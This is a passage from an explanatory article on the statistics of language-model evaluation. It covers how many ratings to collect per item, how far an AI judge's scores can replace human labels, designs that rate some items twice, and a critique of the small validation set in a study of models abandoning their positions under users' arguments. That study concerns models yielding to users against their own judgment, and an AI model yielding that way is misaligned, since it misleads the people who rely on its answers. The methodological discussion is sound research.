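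This seems to contradict the calculation for the two judges, where one rating per item was best. The difference may arise because each model in the simulation gives K random responses per item, so a larger K also reduces the noise in the models' own averages. Researchers can run a judge repeatedly without buying more human ratings. If the judges in the earlier example have fixed scores, their difference in absolute error is 3.3 standard errors with one rating per item and 2.4 with ten.

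These simulations also treat every rating as if it came from a different person. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) resampled real ratings and kept track of who gave them. Tracking the raters raised the p-value from 0.019 to 0.045 on DICES, with 5,000 ratings and majority votes. For toxic comments, where the same people rated batches of 20, it raised the smallest sufficient budget from 500 to 2,500.

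The follow-up also weakens the evidence for a single best K. Majority votes on DICES now worked best with 40 raters instead of one, while one was still best for toxic comments. But the toxicity dataset has only five ratings per comment, so drawing 40 repeats those five. When the researchers reduced DICES to five raters, its results resembled those for toxicity.

### How many human labels a judge can save

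An AI judge can make the budget go further by scoring many items that people haven't rated. Suppose a judge approves 70% of 10,000 chatbot answers. People label a random 200 of them, and their approval rate is 5 percentage points higher than the judge's on the same 200. Adding this difference to the judge's 70% gives a corrected approval rate of 75%.

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a limit on how many human labels such corrections can save. If the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels is ρ, n human labels combined with the judge's scores are worth at most n/(1 − ρ²) human labels alone. When the judge agrees with the labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge saves at most half of the human labels.

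For example, suppose a model gives good answers 80% of the time and the judge agrees with the human labels 80% of the time. If all the judge's mistakes are rejections of good answers, ρ² is 0.375, and 100 human labels used with the judge are as informative as 160 without it. If half its mistakes are rejections of good answers and half are approvals of bad ones, ρ² is 0.14, and the 100 labels are as informative as about 116. A judge that approves everything also agrees with the human labels 80% of the time, but it doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed.

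The proof assumes yes-or-no scores, randomly sampled human labels and methods whose estimates are correct on average. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to judges that give probabilities, but only for the standard correction method. Larger savings are possible when judging is easier than the task itself. For example, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model could make each human label as useful as up to four labels without the judge.

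In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot conversations, the possible gain for yes-or-no scores stayed below a factor of two, except when strong judges evaluated the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Those judges are now old, but the same limit applies to newer ones if the models they evaluate have improved as much.

Correcting a judge's scores can be worse than using the human labels alone. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that its correction helps most when the judge is accurate and the true approval rate is near 50%. Dorner and colleagues avoid the problem by giving an uninformative judge less weight.

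Noise in the human labels also limits how much a judge can help. With numerical ratings and unlimited judge scores, the correction replaces V with the judge error J, so the variance of the average is (KJ + A)/B, and one rating per item is still best. In the running example, the judge makes each rating worth 1.81/1.17 = 1.5 ratings. A perfect judge would make it worth only 1.81/0.81 = 2.2, because the human ratings used to correct the judge would still be noisy.

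### A second rating for some items

A mixed design gets one rating for most items and two for a random subset. As before, half the average squared difference between the two ratings estimates A. Suppose ten items receive these pairs:

4 and 4, 3 and 5, 2 and 2, 5 and 4, 1 and 3, 4 and 4, 3 and 3, 5 and 5, 2 and 4, 4 and 3

The squared differences add up to 14, so their average is 1.4 and A is about 0.70. If the gap between judge and single label has a variance of 1.17 over the whole benchmark, the judge error J is about 1.17 − 0.70 = 0.47.

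Ten pairs are far too few to estimate A reliably. With normally distributed noise, the standard error of A is A × √(2/n) for n pairs, or 0.31 here. The table shows how different subsets would affect a benchmark with 1,000 ratings, using the true values V = 1 and A = 0.81.

| Items rated once | Items rated twice | Standard error of average score | Standard error of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.043 | no estimate |
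| 940 | 30 | 0.043 | 0.21 |
| 800 | 100 | 0.044 | 0.11 |
| 400 | 300 | 0.048 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 500 | 0.053 | 0.05 |

Rating 100 items twice hardly affects the average score, but it gives only a rough estimate of J, with a standard error of about 0.12. If the true J is 0.36, 95% of estimates would fall between 0.12 and 0.60, so the calculated width of a 90% interval for the consensus could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.5 points. Rating 300 items twice would be better if the interval matters.

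The subset has to be random, because choosing items that look difficult would inflate the estimate of A. Methods that send disputed items to experts, such as those tested on the entailment pairs, therefore need a separate random subset to measure noise. A matched human baseline also needs at least four ratings on some items.

Researchers sometimes draw strong conclusions from very small subsets. *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) tested whether models abandon their positions when a user presents philosophical arguments against them. GPT-4o judged the responses, and people labelled 152 items to check its judgments. Two people labelled 30 of those items.

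The two people agreed on whether the model had given way on 70% of those 30 items (kappa 0.395). The judge's kappa with people was between 0.405 and 0.469. Au and Noronha conclude that the main source of error is ambiguity near the boundary between the labels rather than a systematic failure of the judge.

Thirty items are too few to establish that, though it may be true. Agreement of 70% is 21 matches out of 30, with a standard error of 8.4 percentage points. Because chance agreement is about 50%, that error is about 0.17 in kappa, and the 95% range for the human baseline is roughly 0.06 to 0.73. One more match would raise kappa by about 0.07, so the judge's largest lead over the human baseline is about one match.

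Narrowing the range to ±0.10 would take about 330 items with two labels each, more than twice the size of the validation set. But Au and Noronha could have had a better baseline for the same money by using their 182 labels to cover 91 items twice, which would have reduced the standard error of the human kappa from 0.17 to about 0.10.
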